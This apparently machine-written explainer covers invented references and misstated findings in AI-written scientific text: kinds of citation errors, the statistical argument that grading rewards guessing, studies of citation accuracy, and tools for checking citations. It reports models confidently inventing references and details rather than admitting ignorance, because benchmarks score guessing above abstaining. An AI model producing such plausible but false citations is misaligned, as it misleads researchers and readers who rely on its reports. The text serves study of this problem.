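# Invented references and false claims in machine-written scientific text, and how checking against source papers helps

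## What counts as a hallucination in scientific text?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this error differs fundamentally from human hallucination. In scientific text, such errors occur mostly in the reference list and in sentences that report what other researchers found. The citing paper is the one that contains a reference, the cited paper is the work it refers to, and the citing sentence is the sentence in the citing paper that mentions the cited paper.

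People made mistakes of this sort long before language models existed. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a study of reference lists in computing education, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) point out that references have always contained wrong years and garbled author names. They also cite earlier work in their field that found authors misstating the conclusions of papers they cited. A reader often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a bad reference. In 2026, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main learned society for language technology, rejected papers it had already accepted for its conference because they cited works that do not exist. It applied the rule to human and machine errors alike, without trying to determine which were which.

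### How a model writes a sentence

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the text is complete. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

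P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each w is a token and the vertical bar means "given".

A model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Suppose that after "The trial enrolled 120 patients with" it gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.5 and "asthma" 0.3, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over thousands of other tokens. About five runs in ten will continue with diabetes and three with asthma. Each pick changes the probabilities of everything after it, so the runs develop into different sentences, all of which read well. If the trial enrolled patients with asthma, most of these sentences are false, and no step in the calculation compares them with the trial.

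A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, which makes the output close to repeatable. At 1 it picks according to the probabilities the model computed. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, chose 0 for a reference checker because they wanted the same verdict each time. Repeatable output can still be wrong, since the most likely token may be wrong.

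In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. When asked for the title of his dissertation, three models each gave a different wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute such answers to training and testing that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

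Several runs on the same input thus give several candidate sentences, and a second program can score the candidates and keep the best.

### Four kinds of error

A fabricated reference points to a work that does not exist. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 hallucinated references that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One of them credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in virtual environments and gives a journal, volume and page range. The journal is real, but the volume contains no such article. Others are harder to spot. One has a working identifier from the preprint server arXiv, but the link leads to a real paper with a different title and authors, so a reader who follows it without comparing titles will miss the fabrication.

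A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets its details wrong. Ansari's example is MuSR, a paper on multistep reasoning from the ICLR 2024 conference. The reference in the NeurIPS paper leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who was not an author, and places it at a different conference in 2023. Wrong details are often taken from elsewhere, so Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, label a wrong detail "fabricated" when it has no traceable source and "substituted" when it belongs to some other work or version. Their models attributed papers from *Physical Review Letters* to its sibling journal *Physical Review A*, and gave preprint details for papers since published at a conference.

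An unsupported citation points to a work that does not back the statement next to it, although the reference itself may be flawless. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about mRNA vaccines, gave their efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 as about 91%, and attached an identifier from the biomedical index PubMed. The efficacy figure was roughly correct, and the model named the right trial in its text, but the identifier led to a real article on eye disease that never mentions a vaccine.

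The remaining kind of hallucination is a false statement about a source that the model was given as input. Faulty recall or a failed search can't explain this error, because the model had the text. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) gave several systems a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor. The article describes Khan as Goldsmith's likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor, and does not mention Khan having held the office. In scientific text, the input would be the cited paper or its abstract, and the output would be a sentence describing the research.

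Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as hallucinations. Denny and colleagues reserve the term for references that contain demonstrably invented information. They do not apply it, for example, to a reference to a brain-imaging study of writing that omits two of the study's six authors from the middle of the list. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, use a scheme in which an error in the authors, the venue or the year alone is enough to class a reference as "hallucinated". When Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, changed how they scored references to real works with inaccurate details, a different checking tool ranked first. A percentage of "hallucinated references" therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors it includes.

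### Contradicting a source and adding to it

Maynez and colleagues also drew a distinction that most later work has kept. An intrinsic error misrepresents material from the source, as with Khan's term as mayor. An extrinsic error adds something the source does not contain. For example, another system's summary of the same article called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", though no Nigel appears in the text. An intrinsic error need not explicitly contradict the source, although it is usually described as contradicting it. The article never explicitly denies that Khan had been mayor.

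An extrinsic addition can be true. One summary correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article didn't give the year, and the journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary had added it too. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions when they improved a summary. But when their annotators judged summaries of 500 articles, they found unfaithful content in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries that the systems of the time produced. Most of it was extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic material was wrong.

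Scientific citations need a stricter standard than news summaries. A true date in a news summary harms nobody, but a sentence with a citation claims both that something is true and that it can be found in the cited paper. The citation for the vaccine figure was therefore an error, even though the figure was about right.

Kalai and colleagues have since defined the terms somewhat differently, calling an error intrinsic when it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic when it contradicts the training data or the outside world. The correct "2016" would not be an error under their definition. Rates of extrinsic hallucination reported in different papers may therefore measure different things.

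### Memory, sources and similarity

Parametric memory is what a model can recall from training alone, and is named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It works best for famous papers. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5 access to web search and asked it for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. For 49 of them, the model did not search but still got about 85% of the details right. All but one of these 49 were among the most highly cited papers in the test.

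Grounding means tying what a model writes to a source document that someone can check. A system may fetch the document before the model writes or look for one afterwards, or a user may paste it in. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers on text generation with evidence, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) counted 126 approaches that draw on outside sources and 25 that rely on parametric memory, meaning what the model learned in training.

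An entity is a named thing in a scientific text, such as a method, dataset, gene or drug. Entity matching checks whether the entities in a generated sentence also appear in the source document.

A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a passage in such a way that passages with similar content get similar lists. To compare two lists, a program treats them as arrows and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

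cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists position by position and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles and have nothing in common. Users have to choose a cut-off. Shi and colleagues accept a reference without further search when its similarity to one they have already verified exceeds 0.92, and Jeong treats two questions as near-duplicates at 0.90 or above. A high value is good evidence that two passages concern the same subject but poor evidence that they agree, because a sentence and its denial can differ by only one word.

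### Four questions a check can answer

To check whether a cited work exists, a checker searches for its title or identifier in bibliographic databases and on the web. A match is evidence that the work exists, but the lack of one is ambiguous. Denny and colleagues found no matching title in a large academic search engine for 239 references. They treated these only as suspect, because the index might have gaps or the software might have misread the title. Li and colleagues use a separate class, "potential", for ambiguous cases such as blog posts and other sources that scholarly indexes do not cover.

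Checking whether a reference's details are right means comparing each field with the official record. Shi and colleagues score each field 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it is not, then multiply the scores, so one wrong field gives the whole reference a 0. Their rules allow for name variants and for preprints that later appeared elsewhere. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) is more lenient, counting a conflicting identifier or a publication year off by more than one as a major error, and a year off by exactly one as a minor error. Kim and colleagues apply six yes-or-no tests to each reference, such as whether the identifier resolves and whether the authors match. All six concern the bibliographic record. They exclude claims about a paper's content because judging those requires the full text.

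Entity matching checks whether the terms in a generated sentence appear in the source, but it can reject true sentences and accept false ones. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentioned three fugitives, although the number three never appeared in the article. A strict matcher would reject that sentence. The same paper tested a method that replaced entities missing from the source with ones found there, but some replacements were wrong, which left false statements containing only names from the source.

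To decide whether a source supports a sentence, a person has to read the source, or a program has to do something equivalent. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that fact-checks encyclopedia articles written by a model, uses three verdicts. "Supported" means that the evidence states the claim or that the claim follows directly from it. "Refuted" means that the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. Everything else is "insufficient", including all cases where the evidence doesn't address the claim. Without that rule, a checker that treats missing evidence as contradiction inflates the number of false claims.

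A system that does well on one question may do poorly on the others. Jeong checked 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents, which are models that search and use tools on their own, and only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. Among the citations that did, a model used as a judge rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim, while a judge from a different model family rated 10.6% that way. The exact share is uncertain, but by either estimate unsupported citations far outnumbered fabricated ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that existing tests of such agents checked whether sources supported the claims but not whether the cited web addresses existed.

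A false sentence about a real paper can pass several checks. Suppose two fictitious researchers, Hale and Brandt, published a paper in 2019 in which the drug metformin lowered blood sugar in old mice but did not lengthen their lives. A model writes, "Hale and Brandt (2019) found that metformin lengthens the lives of old mice." A database search finds the paper, and the authors, title, journal and year in the reference list match the record. Entity matching finds no problem because metformin and mice both appear in the source, and the sentence's embedding is close to that of the passage it misreports. But the source contradicts the sentence, and a check has to compare their meanings to detect this.

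Checks would have caught slightly different mistakes sooner. If the sentence had given the year as 2017, it would have failed the comparison of details. If it had named rapamycin instead of metformin, entity matching would have flagged it, unless the paper also mentions rapamycin, as a paper on drugs and ageing might well do in its introduction. The paper does not give the animals' sex, so if the model had written that metformin lowered blood sugar in old female mice, the error would have been extrinsic and the right verdict "insufficient", even if all the mice were in fact female.

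## Why do language models invent references and misstate papers?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust this base model so that it answers questions helpfully and makes fewer false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead a model to invent facts even if every document in the collection were true. They also argue that many of these inventions survive post-training because of how developers grade their models.

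### Writing true statements and recognising them

A model can easily avoid stating anything false by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by repeating its training documents word for word. But either model would be bad at predicting new text, which is the aim of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues therefore needed to show that a model that predicts text well will also make errors. They did so by linking the task of writing a statement to that of judging whether a statement is valid.

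They call the judging task Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in this test are true and come from the same source as the training data. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above a threshold, the answer counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". With the threshold at 1/|E|, Kalai and colleagues prove that

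err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes a false statement, and err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that it gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements it rates above 1/|E| and the share of real text that those statements make up.

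In the proof, twice the error rate equals the share of true statements that the model rejects plus the share of false statements that it accepts, because half of the test is true and half is false. Each false statement that it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes these statements at least as often as their share of all errors. For the rejected true statements, if a fifth of real text falls below the threshold, a well-calibrated model also puts about a fifth of its probability there. Nearly all of that fifth goes to false statements, because there are at most |V| true statements below the threshold and none has a probability above 1/|E|.

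Suppose the statements are the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally common in text. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A model has memorised 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200, so it spreads a fifth of its probability evenly over every possible date for those 200 people. Each of these guesses has a probability just below the threshold. In the test, the model accepts the 800 birthdays it has memorised and rejects everything else. It therefore misclassifies a fifth of the true half and none of the false half, so err_iiv is 0.1. Since |V|/|E| is about 0.003 and δ is 0, the model must write a false birthday at least 19.7% of the time, and it actually does so 19.9% of the time.

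The model could avoid these errors by never mentioning the 200 people. It would then put all its probability on statements that make up only 80% of real text, so δ would rise to 0.2 and the bound would fall to zero. The result therefore doesn't make invented facts inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues reject that reading. But pretraining discourages the model from leaving these people out, because whenever δ is above zero, the model could predict text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training pushes it to do so.

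### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts are missing from a training collection, even though nobody can list them. It uses the number of items that appear only once. For example, a birdwatcher who has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, can expect about one in five further sightings to be of a new species.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In full, with at least 99% probability,

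err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question, which is 364 for a birthday. With a billion examples, the two middle terms together take off only about one percentage point. Facts that recur throughout the training data, such as the capitals of countries, rarely cause trouble.

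Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the idea on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records that each listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often records were repeated, they raised the share of facts seen once from 0% to 100%, and the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the share of facts seen once because calibration also got worse, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns then made models overconfident on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training data, which cut false statements by up to 40%. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, so they may be making false statements more common.

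### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing instead. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing an invented fact.

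They propose that each question should come with a stated confidence target t. A correct answer would earn one point, abstaining would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, so the model does better to abstain.

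Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this precaution reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy score, so a developer seeking a high score would have dropped it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved the score at every penalty they tried. Without it, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question, when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points.

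Asking a chatbot for five references, with journal, volume and pages, creates much the same incentive, because a complete entry looks like a better answer than a missing one. Letting the chatbot search the literature doesn't remove this incentive. When the search finds nothing, a guess still scores better than admitting that it found nothing.

### Why references ought to be easier

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version of the result about facts seen once, but they doubt that it covers publications. Papers differ from birthdays because authors want people to find them. Even a paper that nobody cites will usually appear on a CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Apart from very recent work, few papers should appear only once in the training data, so there is no statistical reason why a model must invent references. Kalai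 and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be to blame instead. A model may have many more parameters than there are papers in the world, but those parameters have to store everything else as well.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to list, from parametric memory, five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then checked the 100 references by hand. Only 15 were completely correct, while 68 were corrupted and 17 were fabricated.

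For the real papers, Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training data, and compared the generated reference with the true one by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. References to highly cited papers were much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 between similarity and the logarithm of the citation count. An S-shaped curve fitted to the data has its midpoint at a logarithm of 4.51, or about 90 citations, where the model begins to shift from inventing references to recalling them. Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced many papers almost word for word.

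A paper with 90 citations appears in about 90 reference lists, as well as in indexes and on web pages. Even if the training data contained only some of these, the paper would have appeared in it many times, yet the model still got details wrong. This fits Kalai and Vempala's expectation that facts seen only once can't be the main problem. The general bound still applies, because a model that has stored a reference badly will fail to distinguish the right version from the wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues treat such poor learning as a separate cause of error.

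The upper threshold comes from a cluster of nearly perfect references in which the least-cited paper had 1,248 citations. It doesn't guarantee that references to papers with more citations are correct. For example, GPT-4.1 placed a paper with 12,218 citations in a journal in 2023, although it had appeared at a conference in 2020. The study also covers only one model and one field.

Some of the errors look like mixtures of real papers. When Niimi asked about a marketing method called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 produced an article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". No such article exists, but a real article's title begins with "RFM and CLV", the journal is real, and two of the four listed authors have written a paper together on a different subject. This also happened with a heavily cited paper on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images.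 The paper has 19,612 citations, and the model kept most of its author list but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. Niimi compares this, only as an analogy, to a type of artificial memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into one.

### Which details go wrong

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, studied the separate parts of a reference on a much larger scale. They asked nine fairly small open models for references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles and in batches of 5, 10 or 15, and collected about 108,000 references. A program looked each one up in OpenAlex, an open index of research, and a model with web search rechecked doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

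Every model got the authors wrong more often than any other part of the reference. In batches of 15 references, no model got the authors right for more than 14% of them, while the best model got about 40% of titles and 40% of years right. Citation style made no measurable difference, so formatting does not explain the errors. The first two references in a batch were more accurate than the later ones, probably because the models started with the papers they had memorized best. Models retrained to imitate another model's step-by-step reasoning tended to do worse than the originals, which suggests that the retraining weakened their recall of facts.

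This appears to contradict Niimi, who found that GPT-4.1 recalled first authors at fairly low citation counts but had hardly learned publication years at all. For authors, the results differ because the studies scored them differently. Chen and colleagues treated the whole author list as one field, so a single wrong co-author could make it wrong. Niimi scored the first author separately, and the model hardly ever got the co-authors right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations.

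The two studies measured different things about publication years. Chen and colleagues counted how often the year was right. Niimi asked whether it was right more often for highly cited papers, and found almost no correlation (0.04). Both results can hold because a year, unlike a list of five co-authors, is easy to guess. If most papers on a topic came out within four years, a random choice among the four will be right about a quarter of the time, however famous the paper. Niimi's analysis of the separate fields also covered only the 68 corrupted references, leaving out the 15 in which every detail, including the year, was correct. A shorter paper on the same data, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), had listed the year among the details that the model tended to get right.

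The wording of Niimi's request may also have contributed. It asked for "recent" papers and gave an example format with the year 2023. Niimi prints four faulty references next to the correct versions. The model dated all four to 2023, but the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

### Can a model detect its own inventions?

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, found that they could expose many invented papers by questioning the model that had produced them. They had GPT-4 and several other models each produce 1,000 titles, and counted a title as invented if an exact web search found nothing. They then asked each model, in three separate sessions, who had written each paper. The answers usually agreed if the paper was real and the model had learned about it, but the model often invented different authors each time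 if it had made up the title.

One measure of how well such a method works is its AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real title higher than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Asking GPT-4 about authors gave an AUC of 0.88, and asking it directly whether the paper existed worked about equally well. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better.

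The method fails when an invented title closely resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named the same two authors, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that looking a title up in an index would be more accurate, and that is the obvious choice today. Their result still helps explain the errors, because it shows that a model can contain information about whether a paper is real and write the false reference anyway. They concluded that a better way of generating text might prevent some invented references without any change to the training.

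Chen and colleagues looked for this information inside a model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A model computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers, the successive steps of its calculation. Chen and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate correct reference fields, such as titles and years, from wrong ones. On topics left out of the training, each probe worked well for its own field, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 across the five fields. When they applied a probe to a different field, the AUC dropped to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance. So this model seems to have no general signal that a reference is wrong. In a second model, Mistral-Small-24B, probes carried over to other fields noticeably better, so the separation between fields varies by model. The probes also used numbers computed for references that were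 already complete, so their success doesn't prove that the signal was available before the model wrote the error.

A correlation like this doesn't show what causes the errors, so Chen and colleagues also altered the model's neurons, the small units that carry out its calculations. For each field of a reference, they selected the 30 to 224 neurons, out of about 1.77 million, whose activity best predicted errors. They then strengthened these neurons or switched them off and had the model write new references. The table gives the percentage of references in which each field was correct.

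| Field | Unchanged | Its neurons at four times their activity | Its neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 4.7 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 27.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI (permanent identifier) | 54.6 | 38.1 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Strengthening the neurons made every field less accurate, and title accuracy fell sharply. But strengthening the title neurons also reduced correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, so the change may simply have damaged the model. Chen and colleagues did not strengthen random neurons for comparison.

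Switching off particular neurons gives better evidence because the experiment compared the results with switching off random ones. Titles and authors each became about six percentage points more accurate, while switching off random neurons made them less accurate. But DOI accuracy hardly changed, and years and venues became less accurate. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so six points means about six references, and the overall advantage over random neurons fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The experiment makes it plausible that particular neurons contribute to invented titles and authors, but it is far from providing a method for preventing them.

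### Misstating a paper that is in the prompt

A model can misstate a paper that a user has pasted in, which gaps in memory can't explain. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for such errors, since a program could in principle compare each sentence with the source and discard the false ones. A model that writes its answer directly makes no such comparison, and it can fail even when the prompt contains everything it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. A related model that spelled the word out before answering got it right. Some misreadings of papers may likewise occur because the model doesn't take the steps needed to extract information that is in the text.

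Models can also misstate a paper because the probability of each next word depends on both the paper and what the model learned in training, which can outweigh the paper. In the fictitious metformin study, the drug lowered blood sugar in old mice but did not lengthen their lives. If most of the training text about metformin and ageing reported longer lives, the model might write that here too. Models can add popular terms such as "CNN" to sentences about papers in the same way. Some of these habits come from human writers. The journalist who added the year 2016 to a BBC summary, though the article didn't mention it, gave any model trained on such summaries an example of adding unsupported details.

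Another common error is to state a finding more broadly than the study supports. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 60 men with diabetes, and a summary says that the drug "lowers blood pressure". By leaving out who was studied and switching to the present tense, the summary turns a result about 60 men into a claim about everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such changes in summaries written by chatbots. They analysed 4,900 summaries, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*.

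Peters and Chin-Yee compared chatbots' summaries with ones written by people and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for broad generalisations (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as nearly five times more likely, which slightly overstates the result because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, for instance, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 1.21, or about 55% of the chatbots' summaries, which is still a large difference but less than three times as many. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* notes that the study used only a few types of prompt and mostly medical texts, and that experts wrote the human summaries, so other people's summaries might compare less well with the chatbots'.

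Models that were new in early 2025 tended to do worse than older ones. According to Live Science, chatbots were twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it asked for a simple summary. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) compares this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one. A warning about exaggeration might have a similar effect on a chatbot, but the analogy doesn't explain what happens inside the model. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, but this can help only when the most likely wording is also the cautious one.

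Part of the problem is that scientists often write sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't specify how many patients benefit or which ones. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, call these statements generics and point out that language models often use them too when summarising research. Readers may differ on how many people such a sentence covers. A model can therefore copy a sentence accurately from an abstract and still give readers a broader claim than the data support, and comparing the summary with the abstract would reveal no error.

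## How often does this happen, and how much reaches published papers?

Some researchers ask models for references and count how many are invented, while others search published papers for references to sources that don't exist. Tests of models give far higher rates, because most references in published papers don't come from a model, and an author may delete the false ones before anyone else sees them.

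### Models tested on their own

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science. Each request was for 10, 20 or 30 references, and the models could search the web in half of the runs. The researchers extracted 331,809 references and looked for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. They counted a reference as invalid if they found no title more than 90% similar. They checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and agreed with that label for 392.

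About half of the references were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.92% for GPT-5 and 59.47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors counted as valid, so these figures leave out most corrupted references.

The rate also depended heavily on the field. The average across models was 28.80% in language technology and 80.19% in digital libraries, where even Claude Sonnet 4 reached 97.2%. This may be partly because a small field has fewer famous papers to recall. Every reference that Grok-4-Fast gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, mostly because it had assembled titles from the example papers in the prompt.

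References with recent dates were the least reliable. The share that was invalid was 27.61% for references the models dated to 2000 and 98.75% for those they dated to 2025. The models had seen few or no papers from 2025, so they had almost none to recall. Papers from 2022 or 2023 have also had little time to collect citations, and in Niimi's experiment the models recalled highly cited papers more accurately. Xu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline because researchers usually need a reference for a particular argument rather than 30 for a whole field.

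Developers have since replaced all 13 models. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested old and newer models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, without web search. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. Across all models, 55.4% of answers named a paper found in none of four databases. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their answers were correct in every detail.

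In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a made-up one that had been published, so there was no original paper to recall. The models could still give a real reference, because any existing paper counted, whether or not it suited the passage. They rarely reproduced the published made-up references and usually invented new ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 54.6% of its answers correct in every detail, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.1%. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically right and the model had made up the others.

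Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, declined 52.1% of the requests, responding that it could not give reliable details. Because it declined so often, only 10.2% of all its responses were inventions, the lowest rate in the test, but among the answers it did give, 21.3% were inventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that hardly ever declined, had a slightly higher overall rate of 13.0%.

For models from later in 2026, the nearest evidence comes from law. *NitiBench+* (2026) describes a test in which 33 models cited Thai law from memory. Only 0.2% of the citations from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra named a law or section that does not exist. The same models may well do worse on a scientific paper that only 20 people have cited, because the scientific literature is far larger than a country's statute book, and legal texts constantly repeat what the statutes say.

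Chatbot users can also get different results from those in these tests. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a complete reference and never succeeded, although it consistently got authors and identifiers wrong. Xu and colleagues had found that half of GPT-5's references were invalid, but they asked for long lists, which was probably a harder task. The attempts by Bienz and colleagues were informal, so they can't establish a rate.

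### Estimating inventions from the excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the share of unmatched references had changed since chatbots appeared. They didn't classify individual references as real or invented, because the lack of a match doesn't prove that a reference is invented. They used 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

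Zhao and colleagues' program first searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second search with cleaned-up titles reduced it to 1.54%. The researchers looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers had cited the same title.

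Some references failed all these steps even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because of strange formatting or gaps in the databases. Their share had been fairly stable, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as background and count only the excess. For example, if 0.5% of references were unmatched in the early years and 0.8% in a later month with a million references, they would estimate 3,000 invented references for that month, but could not tell which of the 8,000 unmatched references those were.

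The table gives the estimates for August 2025.

| Archive | Invented references, share of all references | Number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives took in 146,932 invented references in 2025.

The method assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched share after 2022. Databases may cover the newest publications less completely, and papers from 2025 cite more of those, which would inflate the estimate. The method also misses some false references, because an invented title that several papers repeat can pass the Google Scholar test, and a real title with false details counts as a match. Zhao and colleagues therefore think the true number is probably higher. Fields on arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of machine writing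 also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports attributing the excess to machine writing.

The increase is spread across many papers with a small share of unmatched references, rather than concentrated in a few with many. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1. Less experienced authors were more likely to cite works that don't exist. On arXiv, last authors on papers with such citations had published 62.1% less before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The invented references often included the names of prominent researchers.

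### The Lancet audit

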